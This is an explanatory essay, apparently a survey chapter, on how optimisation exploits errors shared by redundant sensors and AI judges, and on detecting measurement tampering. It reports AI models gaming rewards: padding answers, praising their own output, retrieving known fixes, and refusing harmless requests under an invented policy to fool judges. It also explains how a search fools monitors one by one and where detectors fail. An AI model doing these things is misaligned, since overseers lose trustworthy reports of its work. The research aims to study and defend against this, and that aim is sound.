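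Even if the isolation is perfect and every test result reaches the owner unaltered, a program can pass by storing the expected answers to tests it has seen, or by exploiting a gap in the tests, like the addition function that only doubled its first number. Everitt and colleagues call this *gaming* a reward function, as opposed to tampering with it. The agent finds cases that the function wrongly scores highly, without changing the function or its inputs.

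Such behaviour can be widespread even without any interference with the runner. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, used an AI auditor to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to fix bugs in a public benchmark. According to Rogero, the auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. A secure runner would have correctly recorded that these fixes passed, but they were poor evidence that the model could fix a bug nobody had solved before.

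Once the test runner is secure, a hundred tests no longer count as one sensor merely because they share a report. Their value depends on how many different mistakes they can catch. If one programmer wrote them all from the same misreading of the specification, a program built on that misreading will pass every test, and a correct program will fail.

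## How optimisation selects the errors that sensors share

Many sets of sensors resemble tests that share one misreading. They run on separate equipment, but there are some cases that all of them get wrong. Such cases may hardly ever come up in ordinary use. The claim that optimisation will bring them up rests on three premises:

1. Some process selects actions or outputs for their combined score on the sensors.
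2. At least one available action makes every sensor report success without producing the outcome.
3. The process reaches such an action before it reaches the outcome, or at a lower cost.

If all three premises are true, the owner ends up with a fake positive even if the sensors are good. But each premise can be false, and when one is, redundancy still protects the owner.

### Selecting for the combined score

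Whether the first premise holds depends on how the owner uses the readings. An owner who makes 32 products and ships the one with the best average reading is selecting on the readings, while an owner who measures one finished product with three sensors and records the result is not.

People can also select without thinking of it as optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a survey of reward hacking, covers rewriting prompts as well as training and choosing among finished outputs. Someone who rewrites a model's instructions twenty times and keeps the version that a panel of judges likes best is optimising against the panel. According to the survey, repeated optimisation of this kind can expose blind spots that the judges share.

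Most experiments use either *best-of-K* selection or reinforcement learning. In best-of-K selection, a system generates *K* candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, so it can only pick from what it already produces. Reinforcement learning changes the system itself, making high-scoring outputs more common. The system also produces variations on those outputs, and after many rounds it may write outputs that the original system would almost never have produced.

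### Rare joint failures in a large search

The second premise is about whether joint failures exist, whereas a reliability figure describes how often they happen. Three independent sensors that each fail on 1% of actions all fail together on only 1 in 1,000,000, but a search that tries a million random actions will come across at least one such action with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 63%.

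After three million tries, the probability is 95%.

Shared failures make the search much shorter. If 5% of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, as in the beta-factor model, that cause makes all three sensors fail together on 0.05 × 0.01 of actions, or 1 in 2,000, so the search needs about 2,000 tries on average. A fourth sensor would raise the average for independent sensors from a million tries to a hundred million, but with the shared cause the average would stay close to 2,000.

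Adversarial correlation appears even when the sensors' errors are independent. Over all possible actions, knowing that the first sensor is wrong doesn't help predict whether the second is wrong, and an engineer who measured the correlation on ordinary actions would correctly find zero. But all three sensors are wrong on every fake positive that the search returns, because the search discards every action that fools only one or two.

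A search that can build on partial success needs far fewer tries. Suppose a different trick fools each sensor, the tricks still work in combination, and the score rises with each sensor fooled. The search finds a trick for the first sensor in about 100 tries and keeps it, then needs about 100 more for each of the other two. It needs about 300 tries instead of a million, because the numbers of tries needed to fool independent sensors add up instead of multiplying.

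### Fake success before real success

The third premise is usually false for easy tasks, because a search finds a real success long before it finds a rare fake one. It is most likely to be true for tasks near the limit of what a system can do.

Number theory has an extreme case, in which success can only be faked. If a number *n* is prime, then *n* divides *a*<sup>*n*</sup> − *a* for every whole number *a*. The Fermat test checks this for one value of *a*, and careful users repeat it with several. But a few non-prime numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every value of *a*. There are only 7 of them below 10,000, compared with 1,229 primes, so a number picked at random from that range that always passes is more than 99% likely to be prime.

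Now suppose a program looks for a number between 10 and 10,000 that always passes and also ends in 5. No prime in that range ends in 5, so the search can return only 1105 or 2465, both Carmichael numbers. Testing more values of *a* would not change that result.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested what determines which flaw training finds first. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with an AI judge's verdict as the only reward. Such judges accept some answers that have no content, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 patterns like these, the researchers multiplied how often the model produced the pattern at the start of training by how often the judge accepted it. The product is the pattern's *exposure*, the expected number of times training rewards it at each step.

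The model exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first one it exploited always had the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was the first exploited in only 6 of those 12 runs. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the starting model solved about 17% of the time, compared with about 76% for easy ones. The training method compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When few honest answers succeed, a successful trick scores further above that average, and Lyu and colleagues calculate that it received about 2.6 times as much reinforcement on hard problems as on easy ones.

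Their experiment also shows how the third premise can fail. The original model produced any of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers had to plant them by first training the model on examples. In runs without this training, no exploitation appeared in 300 steps, although the judge had the same flaws.

### How much error a search picks up

When the sensors give numbers and the search maximises their average, its gain from errors has a mathematical limit. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive it for best-of-K selection. Sensor *j*'s error on a candidate is

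*e*<sub>*j*</sub> = *c* + *u*<sub>*j*</sub>,

where *c* is the common-mode error and *u*<sub>*j*</sub> is the sensor-specific error. For *J* sensors whose errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the earlier formula gives the averaged error a variance of *v* = ρ + (1 − ρ)/*J*.

The averaged error is zero for a typical candidate, but the search doesn't choose a typical candidate. Among *K* candidates, the expected value of the largest averaged error is at most

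√(2*v* log *K*),

with the natural logarithm. The proof is short. Let *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>*K*</sub> be the averaged errors and *M* the largest of them. For any positive number λ,

*e*<sup>λE[*M*]</sup> ≤ E[*e*<sup>λ*M*</sup>] ≤ E[*e*<sup>λ*z*<sub>1</sub></sup>] + … + E[*e*<sup>λ*z*<sub>*K*</sub></sup>] ≤ *K e*<sup>λ²*v*/2</sup>.

The first step holds because the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials. The second holds because *M* is one of the errors in the sum. The third holds for normally distributed errors and for any errors whose extreme values are no more common than theirs. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[*M*] ≤ (log *K*)/λ + λ*v*/2. The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 log *K*/*v*), which gives the bound.

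The table applies the bound to 32 candidates and sensors with a correlation of 0.5. The last two columns assume normal errors and show how much of an error of that size is common-mode on average.

| Sensors averaged | Variance *v* | Bound on largest error | Common-mode share | Common-mode part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.63 | 50% | 1.32 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 2.08 | 80% | 1.67 |
| Infinitely many | 0.5 | 1.86 | 100% | 1.86 |

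Four sensors lower the bound by about a fifth, and no number of sensors can lower it by as much as a third. But the common-mode part grows, both as a share and in absolute terms. A candidate can win on a single sensor because of that sensor's own quirks, but quirks count for less with four sensors, so the winner is more likely to be a candidate that benefits from errors all the sensors share.

A larger search can cancel the benefit of additional sensors. The bound is 2.63 both for one sensor with 32 candidates and for infinitely many sensors with 1,024. But the bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, and doubling its value at 32 candidates takes about a million.

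The search also selects for real quality. If quality varies among the candidates as much as one sensor's error does, and both are normally distributed, the winner among 32 candidates is on average better than a typical candidate by 1.46 units with one sensor, 1.62 with four, and 2.07 if chosen by true quality. Under these assumptions, more search and more sensors always help, and the shared errors remove only part of the gain.

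Those assumptions suit best-of-K better than training. The bound still holds when a search uses earlier scores to choose its next candidates, provided that each new candidate's error averages zero and is no more prone to extremes than before. If training has steered a model towards a shared flaw, this condition fails because its candidates' errors average above zero. Afrin and Shihab do not claim that their bound covers this case.

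### Errors with heavy tails

The number *v* has to limit the extreme errors as well as the ordinary spread, and tampering can make these very different. Suppose that 1 candidate in 10,000 exploits a flaw that adds 20 to every sensor's reading. This raises the variance of the averaged error by only about 0.04, which an ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect. If the owner of the four sensors in the table assumed the errors were normally distributed, the bound for 10,000 candidates would be about 3.5. But there is a 63% chance that at least one of those candidates exploits the flaw, and it would win easily.

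Errors like this, where extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution, are called *heavy-tailed*. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how such errors affect reinforcement learning. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a model drifts too far from its original behaviour, hoping to limit the damage from errors in the reward. If those errors are light-tailed, the best policies under the penalty reach arbitrarily high real quality as developers loosen it. But when the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the original model.

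Kwa and colleagues measured actual reward models and found that the errors looked light-tailed, but they expect that the errors in some future sources of reward may not be. A test runner that a program can alter is probably one such source, since a single change can turn every failure into a pass.

Extreme errors also make the choice of rule for combining readings more important. If the flaw adds 20 to only one of four sensors' readings, the average rises by 5, while the median and the minimum hardly change.

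### Experiments with reward models

Two papers from 2023 tested whether several reward models are harder to exploit than one. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large reward model as the ground truth and trained five much smaller ones to imitate its preferences. To simulate disagreement among human raters, they gave the small models some training data in which 25% of the preferences were wrong. They then optimised a language model against the average of the five scores, the minimum, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

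With best-of-K selection, the minimum and the penalised average kept improving real quality up to 12,500 candidates, while the plain average eventually made quality worse when the training data contained errors. With reinforcement learning, the researchers eliminated the declines in quality only when they combined either the minimum or the penalised average with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

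Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used preferences from real people in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less hopeful conclusion. Their ensembles of five reward models also beat single ones, particularly when the five were pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage of training on general text). In one summarisation test using best-of-K, outputs chosen by such an ensemble beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for one whose members shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

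But reinforcement learning exploited errors that all five reward models in the ensemble shared. An assistant trained to be helpful began to write about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had this format. Summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. All five models scored these changes favourably. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the model's outputs far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

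In experiments with up to 32 candidates per problem, Afrin and Shihab found that judges help, but only to a limited extent. In one test, four judges from three model families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. Compared with using one of those judges alone, using all four reduced the overstatement of the winner's quality by about a third, but the gap between the winner and the best candidate by only about a tenth.

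In their main test, the researchers had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, where they could check which answers were right. At least one answer was right for 44 of the problems. Selecting answers by the average of five judges' scores gave a right answer for 12 of those 44, and using only the judge that had done best on separate problems gave 9. Using the minimum score, a penalty for disagreement, or a weighting based on the judges' correlations gave 13 each. With so few problems, none of these differences from the plain average is statistically clear.

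The benefit of using a panel rather than a single judge is clearer. The average of five judges chose right answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it reduced the overstatement. But it still failed to choose a right answer on most problems where one was available. The model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of problems per attempt, which made the judges' task especially hard.

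### Training against today's judges

More recent work uses general-purpose language models as judges, often with a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer should contain. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with two such judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results. Training on DeepSeek alone gave a score of 0.338, and on Gemini alone 0.296. Training on the average of the two gave 0.307, so adding Gemini to DeepSeek lowered the score. Leaving out the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised it to 0.347, although this cannot remove errors that both judges make.

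All four judges shared a preference for long answers, so averaging their scores would not have removed it. The untrained model's answers averaged 1,610 characters, and training on any one of the judges raised this to between about 3,000 and 4,700. The extra length seems to have achieved little, because a run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a length penalty kept answers short without lowering the score.

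Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used strict AI judges to train models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Several judges doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. When the reward depended on a majority vote of five judges, the vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers of this kind in the training data. On new questions, the two models trained this way refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. Because the judges' shared error was a false rejection, it did not create fake positives, but the majority vote failed to remove it and the models generalised it from a dozen examples to the whole category.

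A single judge often checks every item in a rubric, even though the items can look like separate sensors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a single judge and checked the results with three stronger judges from different companies. At regular intervals, they took the rubric items that the training judge newly marked as satisfied and counted how many all three outside judges rejected.

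With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new medical credits that were rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all items. That percentage has a different denominator, but the contrast shows that a judge's ordinary error rate is a poor guide to the errors that training will select.

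The two training judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. Both gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, implied the required point without stating it, or was only roughly on topic. A panel of the two would therefore have had much the same weaknesses as either one.

The rubric was another shared cause. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while strong judges without it preferred the original. The trained model covered more points, but its answers were less accurate and less concise. The rubric rewarded coverage, so no judge that followed it faithfully would have caught the problem.

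An exploit can also work on judges that took no part in the training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model against a judge that had learned to imitate the reasoning of a larger one, gpt-oss-120b. After 700 to 1,000 training steps, the small model's scores from the larger judge began to rise quickly. The model was refusing harmless requests, inventing a policy that forbade them, and adding a note that praised the refusal. This fooled the larger judge even after the researchers had warned it about the pattern. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred the model's creative writing to that of a much stronger model about 90% of the time.

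These judges were not independent, since the first had imitated the second, and the second and third both come from OpenAI. The researchers also trained a judge that had never seen the larger judge's reasoning. On ordinary answers, it agreed with the larger judge almost as well as the first judge did, scoring 85.1 out of 100 compared with 85.9. But models trained against it learned tricks that worked only on that judge. Two pairs of judges can therefore agree equally well in an ordinary test, even though the same exploit fools both judges in one pair and only one judge in the other.

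### When every sensor must pass

An owner can avoid rewarding partial tampering by using the lowest sensor reading as the score. If one sensor still shows failure, tampering with the others doesn't raise the score, and the step-by-step search described above again takes a million tries instead of 300. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that it has already rewarded, so it may never learn to tamper with every sensor.

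Lyu and colleagues' results give this objection some support. Suppose a judge accepts a trick 60% of the time. Three such judges deciding independently would all accept it about 22% of the time, and five would all accept it about 8% of the time. On the hard problems in that experiment, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers, so a trick that passed 8% of the time would do worse than the average answer, and training would make it rarer. The judge xVerify accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, so a panel that included it and required a unanimous vote would have rejected them nearly every time.

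But on problems that the model almost never solves, a trick that works 8% of the time may be its best option. The 8% figure also depends on the judges deciding independently. If all five accept the trick because of the same weakness, it still works 60% of the time. Coste and colleagues write that taking the minimum works as long as at least one member of the ensemble doesn't overestimate the reward.

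Training can therefore find full tampering without passing through partial tampering, if one change fools every sensor. *AdvancedIF* (2025), a benchmark and training method for following instructions, gave a reward only when an answer met every item in its rubric. In early runs, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into passing the answer. One remark could affect every item because the same judge checked them all. Adding two items that had the judge check for such tricks solved the problem in those experiments.

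A minimum rule still rewards partial tampering when the readings are numbers, although it makes the search fool the sensors in a particular order. If three sensors read 3, 5 and 7, fooling the lowest raises the score from 3 to 5, and then fooling the next raises it to 7.

Requiring a result to pass every sensor also means rejecting more good results. If three sensors each wrongly reject 5% of good results, and their errors are independent, together they will reject about 14%. These extra rejections may help explain the rule's mixed record. It did well in Coste and colleagues' experiments, but Eisenstein and colleagues found it generally worse than the alternatives, apart from a slight advantage with some of their smaller reward models.

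A minimum rule affects only the training that uses it, so the owner also has to consider what the model learned elsewhere. The model may already have learned a trick on an easier task with a single weak judge. Whether the trick carries over depends on what kind it is. Yue and Vance found that when a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model usually learned it for that one question, and only about 9% of the effect reached new questions. But when they rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Praising its own answer is a general habit, like giving long answers, so a model that has learned it from one judge can try it on a whole panel from the first day of training.

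## What agreement and disagreement between sensors reveal

An owner has only the readings, so they usually cannot tell directly whether a system has learned a trick that works on the whole panel of sensors. People tend to trust readings that agree and investigate readings that differ. Disagreement shows that at least one sensor is wrong, but agreement shows much less, because some errors leave the readings consistent.

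### Errors that leave no trace

Suppose three thermometers hang in a room at 20 degrees, and one reads 3 degrees too high. The readings are 23, 20 and 20, and averaging them gives an estimate of 21. The differences between the readings and the estimate, called *residuals*, are 2, −1 and −1. A consistency check that raises an alarm when residuals are large can detect this fault. If all three thermometers read 3 degrees too high, the estimate is 23 and every residual is zero, so the check raises no alarm.

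When the estimate is the average of three sensors, an error in one sensor, (*c*, 0, 0), leaves residuals of (2*c*/3, −*c*/3, −*c*/3), while the same error in all three, (*c*, *c*, *c*), leaves none. Even the first error is only partly visible, because it is the sum of a shared part, (*c*/3, *c*/3, *c*/3), which shifts the estimate, and a remainder, which produces the residuals.

False readings can be consistent without being equal. Suppose two meters measure the power going to two different factories, and a third measures the total. The true values are 30, 50 and 80. If an attacker adds 10 to the first meter alone, the readings become 40, 50 and 80, which do not add up. If the attacker also adds 10 to the third meter, they become 40, 50 and 90, which do add up, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the second meter.

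Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, worked out the general condition. A grid's control centre uses meter readings, *y*, to estimate the grid's state, *x*, a list of quantities such as the voltage angle at each point in the network. In a simplified linear model,

*y* = *Hx* + *e*,

where *e* is ordinary meter error and *H* is a matrix (a table of numbers) that gives each meter's response to each part of the state. For the thermometers, *H* is a column of three ones. For the factories, its rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

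The control centre finds the state *x̂* that best fits the readings, and raises an alarm if the residuals, *y* − *Hx̂*, are too large overall. Now an attacker picks any false change *c* to the state and adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. Every meter changes by exactly as much as it would if the state had really changed by *c*, so the best estimate becomes *x̂* + *c*. The new residuals are

(*y* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *y* − *Hx̂*,

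the same as before the attack. If the honest readings pass the check, the false ones pass too.

Engineers already had methods for finding several bad meters whose errors interact. Liu and colleagues point out that these methods all rely on the same test of the residuals to decide whether anything is wrong. A better test would not help, because a real grid in state *x* + *c* could produce exactly the same readings. The control centre would need outside information, such as the maximum power a factory can use.

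In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker could usually insert a chosen error into one state variable by altering 10 meters. The attacker has to know *H*, which depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines and is generally hard to obtain. A search can sometimes succeed without knowing *H* if it can try many changes and keep those that pass.

### What a panel's scores leave open

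AI judges have the same problem as the thermometers. Suppose a panel scores long answers one point higher than short ones. Long answers may really be one point better, or they may be no better and every judge may overrate them by a point. Both explanations fit the scores equally well.

Afrin and Shihab prove that this is true of any common-mode error that varies between answers. Let *q* be an answer's true quality and *e*<sub>*j*</sub> the error of judge *j*, so that the judge's score is *q* + *e*<sub>*j*</sub>. Take any quantity *h* that varies between answers and averages zero, such as a bonus for long answers and a matching penalty for short ones. Then

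*q* + *e*<sub>*j*</sub> = (*q* + *h*) + (*e*<sub>*j*</sub> − *h*).

The scores would be the same if the true quality were *q* + *h* and every judge's error were lower by *h*, so no statistic based on the scores alone can show how much of this error the judges share. To find out, the owner needs either an *external anchor*, meaning separate evidence of quality such as an answer key, or a further assumption about quality or the judges' errors.

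Disagreement between judges measures only their sensor-specific errors. If these have variance Var(*u*), then for *J* judges

average disagreement = ((*J* − 1)/*J*) Var(*u*).

A panel whose judges agree more can be much less accurate. Disagreement here is the average squared difference between a judge's score and the panel's mean. Consider two panels of four judges who each have an error variance of 1. If the first panel's errors are entirely sensor-specific, its disagreement is 0.75 and the variance of its average error is 0.25. If 90% of the error variance in the second panel is common-mode, its disagreement is only 0.075, but the variance of its average error is 0.925.

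An anchor helps only if it is accurate enough. Researchers often treat a stronger judge's score as the true quality and subtract it from each panel member's score. Any error in the stronger judge's score then shifts every panel member's estimated error equally, so it looks like common-mode error. If the stronger judge's errors are unrelated to the panel's, the estimate of common-mode error will be too high. If the stronger judge shares the panel's bias, the subtraction removes that bias and the estimate may be too low.

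Afrin and Shihab propose using two anchors whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. In simulations, this method recovered the true variance to within 0.002. Suitable anchors are harder to find in practice. When two judges from different model families ranked answers, their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Even with exact answers as one anchor, 80 pairs of answers were far too few for a useful guarantee, and a precise enough estimate would have needed about 100,000.

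### When unanimity lowers confidence

Strong agreement can even be a reason for doubt. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) illustrate this with a police line-up, in which a witness tries to pick out the culprit from a suspect and several other people. Based on earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13.3% of the time. They also suppose that 1 line-up in 100 is biased, for instance because only the suspect fits the description, and that each witness in a biased line-up picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty.

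If half of all suspects are guilty and *n* witnesses all pick the suspect, Bayes' rule gives the probability of guilt as

(0.99 × 0.52<sup>*n*</sup> + 0.01 × 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>) ÷ (0.99 × (0.52<sup>*n*</sup> + 0.133<sup>*n*</sup>) + 0.02 × 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>).

| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | Guilt, if no line-up is biased | Guilt, if 1 in 100 is biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 2 | 94% | 91% |
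| 3 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 59% |

If there is a 1% chance that a line-up is biased, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and then falls. In a fair line-up, ten witnesses would all pick a guilty suspect only about 1 time in 700, because each witness fails to identify the culprit nearly half the time. In a biased line-up, all ten would pick the suspect about 35% of the time. After ten unanimous witnesses, there is an 83% chance that the line-up was biased, in which case their evidence is worthless.

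Even if only 1 line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten provide less evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues see the same reasoning in a rule of ancient Jewish law that a defendant in a capital case went free if all the judges, normally 23, voted to convict.

Confidence falls steeply because the witnesses are unreliable, so they rarely all agree without a shared fault. Suppose instead that each sensor passes 99% of real successes and 1% of failures, half of all cases are real successes, and a shared fault makes every sensor pass in 1 case in 1,000. Three unanimous passes then give 99.90% confidence in a real success, and a hundred give 99.73%. With sensors this accurate, the fault mainly limits how high confidence can go. If a fault leaves the sensors slightly informative, confidence falls at first but eventually rises again as more readings arrive.

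Distrusting perfect agreement between sensors works better against accidents than against optimisation. If an owner rejects results that look too consistent, a search can find fake successes in which the sensors disagree by a more natural amount. Stuxnet replayed readings recorded from the plant itself, so they already had a realistic pattern.

### What failed tampering leaves behind

An owner who trains an AI system often has more than one set of readings. They may have records of thousands of attempts and a model that predicts the readings from a description of the system's actions. Roger and colleagues suggest two ways to use this extra information.

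A detector might learn to recognise successful tampering from failed attempts, which can leave the sensors with inconsistent readings. For example, if a thief hacks only one of two cameras, the pictures contradict each other. When an honest attempt at a task fails, all the sensors are more likely to report the failure.

The other approach is to examine how the model arrives at its prediction. If the diamond is safe, the model may work this out once and use it to predict all the readings. If someone has faked the readings, the model has to predict them from the tricks that produced them. The calculations inside the model may therefore differ even when its predictions are the same.

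To test these ideas, Roger and colleagues built four datasets. Each has a *trusted set* of simple examples in which all the measurements match the ground truth, and a harder *untrusted set* in which some examples are fake positives. The detection methods can use the measurements in both sets but not the ground truth in the untrusted set.

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Trusted examples | Training examples |
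|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | the diamond is still in the vault | shine, hardness and name | programs built from 29 simple templates | 25,000 in each of eight versions |
| Stories | the company meets its profit target | bank website, phone call and transactions | stories in very simple English | 3,825 |
| Text properties | a text meets a stated condition | three features of an edited copy | a separate set of conditions | 5,313 |
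| Function correctness | a program is correct | 5 to 10 tests | functions of four lines or fewer | 113,560 |

The text-properties dataset is the most artificial. A language model edits a text according to a list of conditions. If the last condition is met, the model adds joy, confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film. Three measurements check for positive emotions, predictions and film references. Edits for the other conditions can add similar features, so all three checks may pass even when the last condition is not met.

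Roger and colleagues scored each detector by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen real success a higher score than a randomly chosen fake positive. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUROC was calculated only on examples in which every measurement passed, so a detector can't improve it by flagging measurements that visibly disagree.

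### Four ways to detect a fake positive

All four methods start with a language model trained to predict the measurements. Three then train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations (the numbers it calculates while processing an example) as input.

*Probing for evidence of tampering* trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones with inconsistent measurements, leaving out all untrusted examples with consistent measurements. Roger and colleagues then apply the probe to the examples that passed every check, hoping that successful tampering resembles failed tampering in the model's activations.

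*Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to distinguish trusted from untrusted examples, using only examples that passed every check. It relies on fake positives looking less like the trusted examples than real successes do. *Probing after concept erasure* first removes the information in the activations that best predicts whether all the measurements will pass, then trains a probe on the trusted set, in the hope that what remains reflects the outcome itself.

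*Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the model instead of adding a probe. The model learns to predict individual measurements from all the examples, but when it learns to predict whether every measurement will pass, training skips the untrusted examples where they all passed. If this works as intended, the model will base the overall prediction on whether the diamond is there and never learn to base it on tricks that make every measurement pass.

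### Results on the four datasets

The methods did best on the vault programs. Probing for evidence of tampering reached an AUROC of 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. A simpler version of exclusion fine-tuning, which did not train on the individual measurements, reached 0.90, so exclusion fine-tuning probably doesn't succeed for the reason its designers had in mind.

Roger and colleagues compared these scores with a ceiling, a probe trained on the true labels. They describe the gap inconsistently, writing in the main text that no method came close to the ceiling but reporting in a summary table that four did. For the best method, the gap is at most 0.07, because an AUROC cannot exceed 1. The best probe ranked 7% of pairs in the wrong order, and if the ceiling is close to 1, most of those mistakes were avoidable.

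The detectors, including the probes, did about as well on programs that used action templates missing from their dataset. Each version of the dataset left out a quarter of the harder templates. Roger and colleagues then set a cut-off without the true labels by treating the scores as two overlapping bell curves. They aimed to let through 5% of the fake positives, and the two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. They warn that this method may be harder to apply to real data, where different kinds of tampering could produce several groups of scores.

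On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering was again the best method, but it scored far below a nearly perfect ceiling. Some simpler methods scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate fake successes above real ones. Many honest plans in this dataset sound suspicious because they involve hacking or forgery to make money. In an easier version, where honest plans rarely sounded like tampering, the tampering and dirtiness probes were almost perfect.

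Probing for evidence of tampering beat the simple baselines on text properties but fell well short of the ceiling. On function correctness, no method beat the baselines, which trained the model on the trusted set or on all the measurements.

Inconsistent measurements are poor evidence of tampering in both datasets. An ordinary bug often makes a program pass some tests and fail others without any tampering. The models also predicted the measurements less accurately, with AUROCs of roughly 0.75 to 0.85, compared with more than 0.9 for the vault programs and stories. The results therefore do not show whether the methods would fail on realistic tampering or only on datasets that lack its usual clues.

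### Later work on unusual reasoning

Researchers have also tried to detect tampering without any examples of failed attempts. The Alignment Research Center proposed *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which flags cases where a model produces a normal-looking output through abnormal internal computation. A detector learns what the model's activations look like on trusted cases, then measures how much the activations on a new case differ.

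EleutherAI, a research organisation, tested this on "quirky" models, which it trained to answer correctly if the prompt named Alice and to use an unreliable rule if it named Bob. The detector, which had to recognise when a model was in its Bob mode, had an average AUROC of 0.95. But when EleutherAI repeated the work with a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, detection was much worse on tasks other than arithmetic, which it called discouraging.

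Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that the early detectors had partly learned to recognise the name Alice. They replaced the names Alice and Bob with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and tested them on hard questions with names the detectors had not seen. Detection was worse or no better on all but one dataset.

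The new results depended heavily on the task. The average AUROC over all the detectors ranged from 0.86 to 0.97 on five kinds of arithmetic. For Llama, it was 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on questions about the sentiment of a text, although Llama had learned to switch between the two modes on both. The population result is hard to interpret because the correct answers differed greatly between the training and test questions. For the older Mistral 7B model, the average was 0.91 on populations but no better than chance on sentiment.

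When the Alice and Bob methods led to the same answer, a standard detector on Mistral still distinguished the two modes with an AUROC of 0.83, about as well as when the answers differed. This supports the idea that identical outputs can have different internal causes. However, the result may partly reflect the model's recognition of Bob-like names, a cue that would be missing in a real case of tampering.

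The detectors also tended to do well or badly on the same datasets. Across datasets and layers of the model, the scores of different activation-based detectors correlated at 0.97 to 0.99. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the model contributed to its answer were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two types did not improve the results. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful when mistakes have minor consequences, but are not ready for high-stakes use.

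Probes can also test for deception directly. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) tested several probes, including one trained on only two pairs of yes-or-no statements. They detected one kind of model 96% to 100% of the time. The fanatics in the title are models with no conflict between what they believe and what they say, so a probe that tests for that conflict will find nothing.

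### If tampering never visibly fails

Learning from inconsistent readings requires some tampering attempts to fail. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that a trained system may produce very few such failures. Training discourages actions that leave contradictory readings, so the system may produce many real successes, many complete fakes and almost nothing in between.

One proposal is to have people write examples of partial tampering, which should be easier than fooling every sensor. Another possibility is to train a copy of the system with a smaller penalty for inconsistency and run it where tampering does little harm. Either approach could supply the missing examples, but a detector trained on them would help only if the original system's tampering looked similar.

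Tampering with a shared channel or pipeline may not produce contradictory sensor readings, even when it fails. If an attempt to overwrite `print` does nothing, the owner sees the honest readings from an empty vault, and if it works, the owner sees a diamond. Neither outcome produces the mixed readings that the tampering probe needs.

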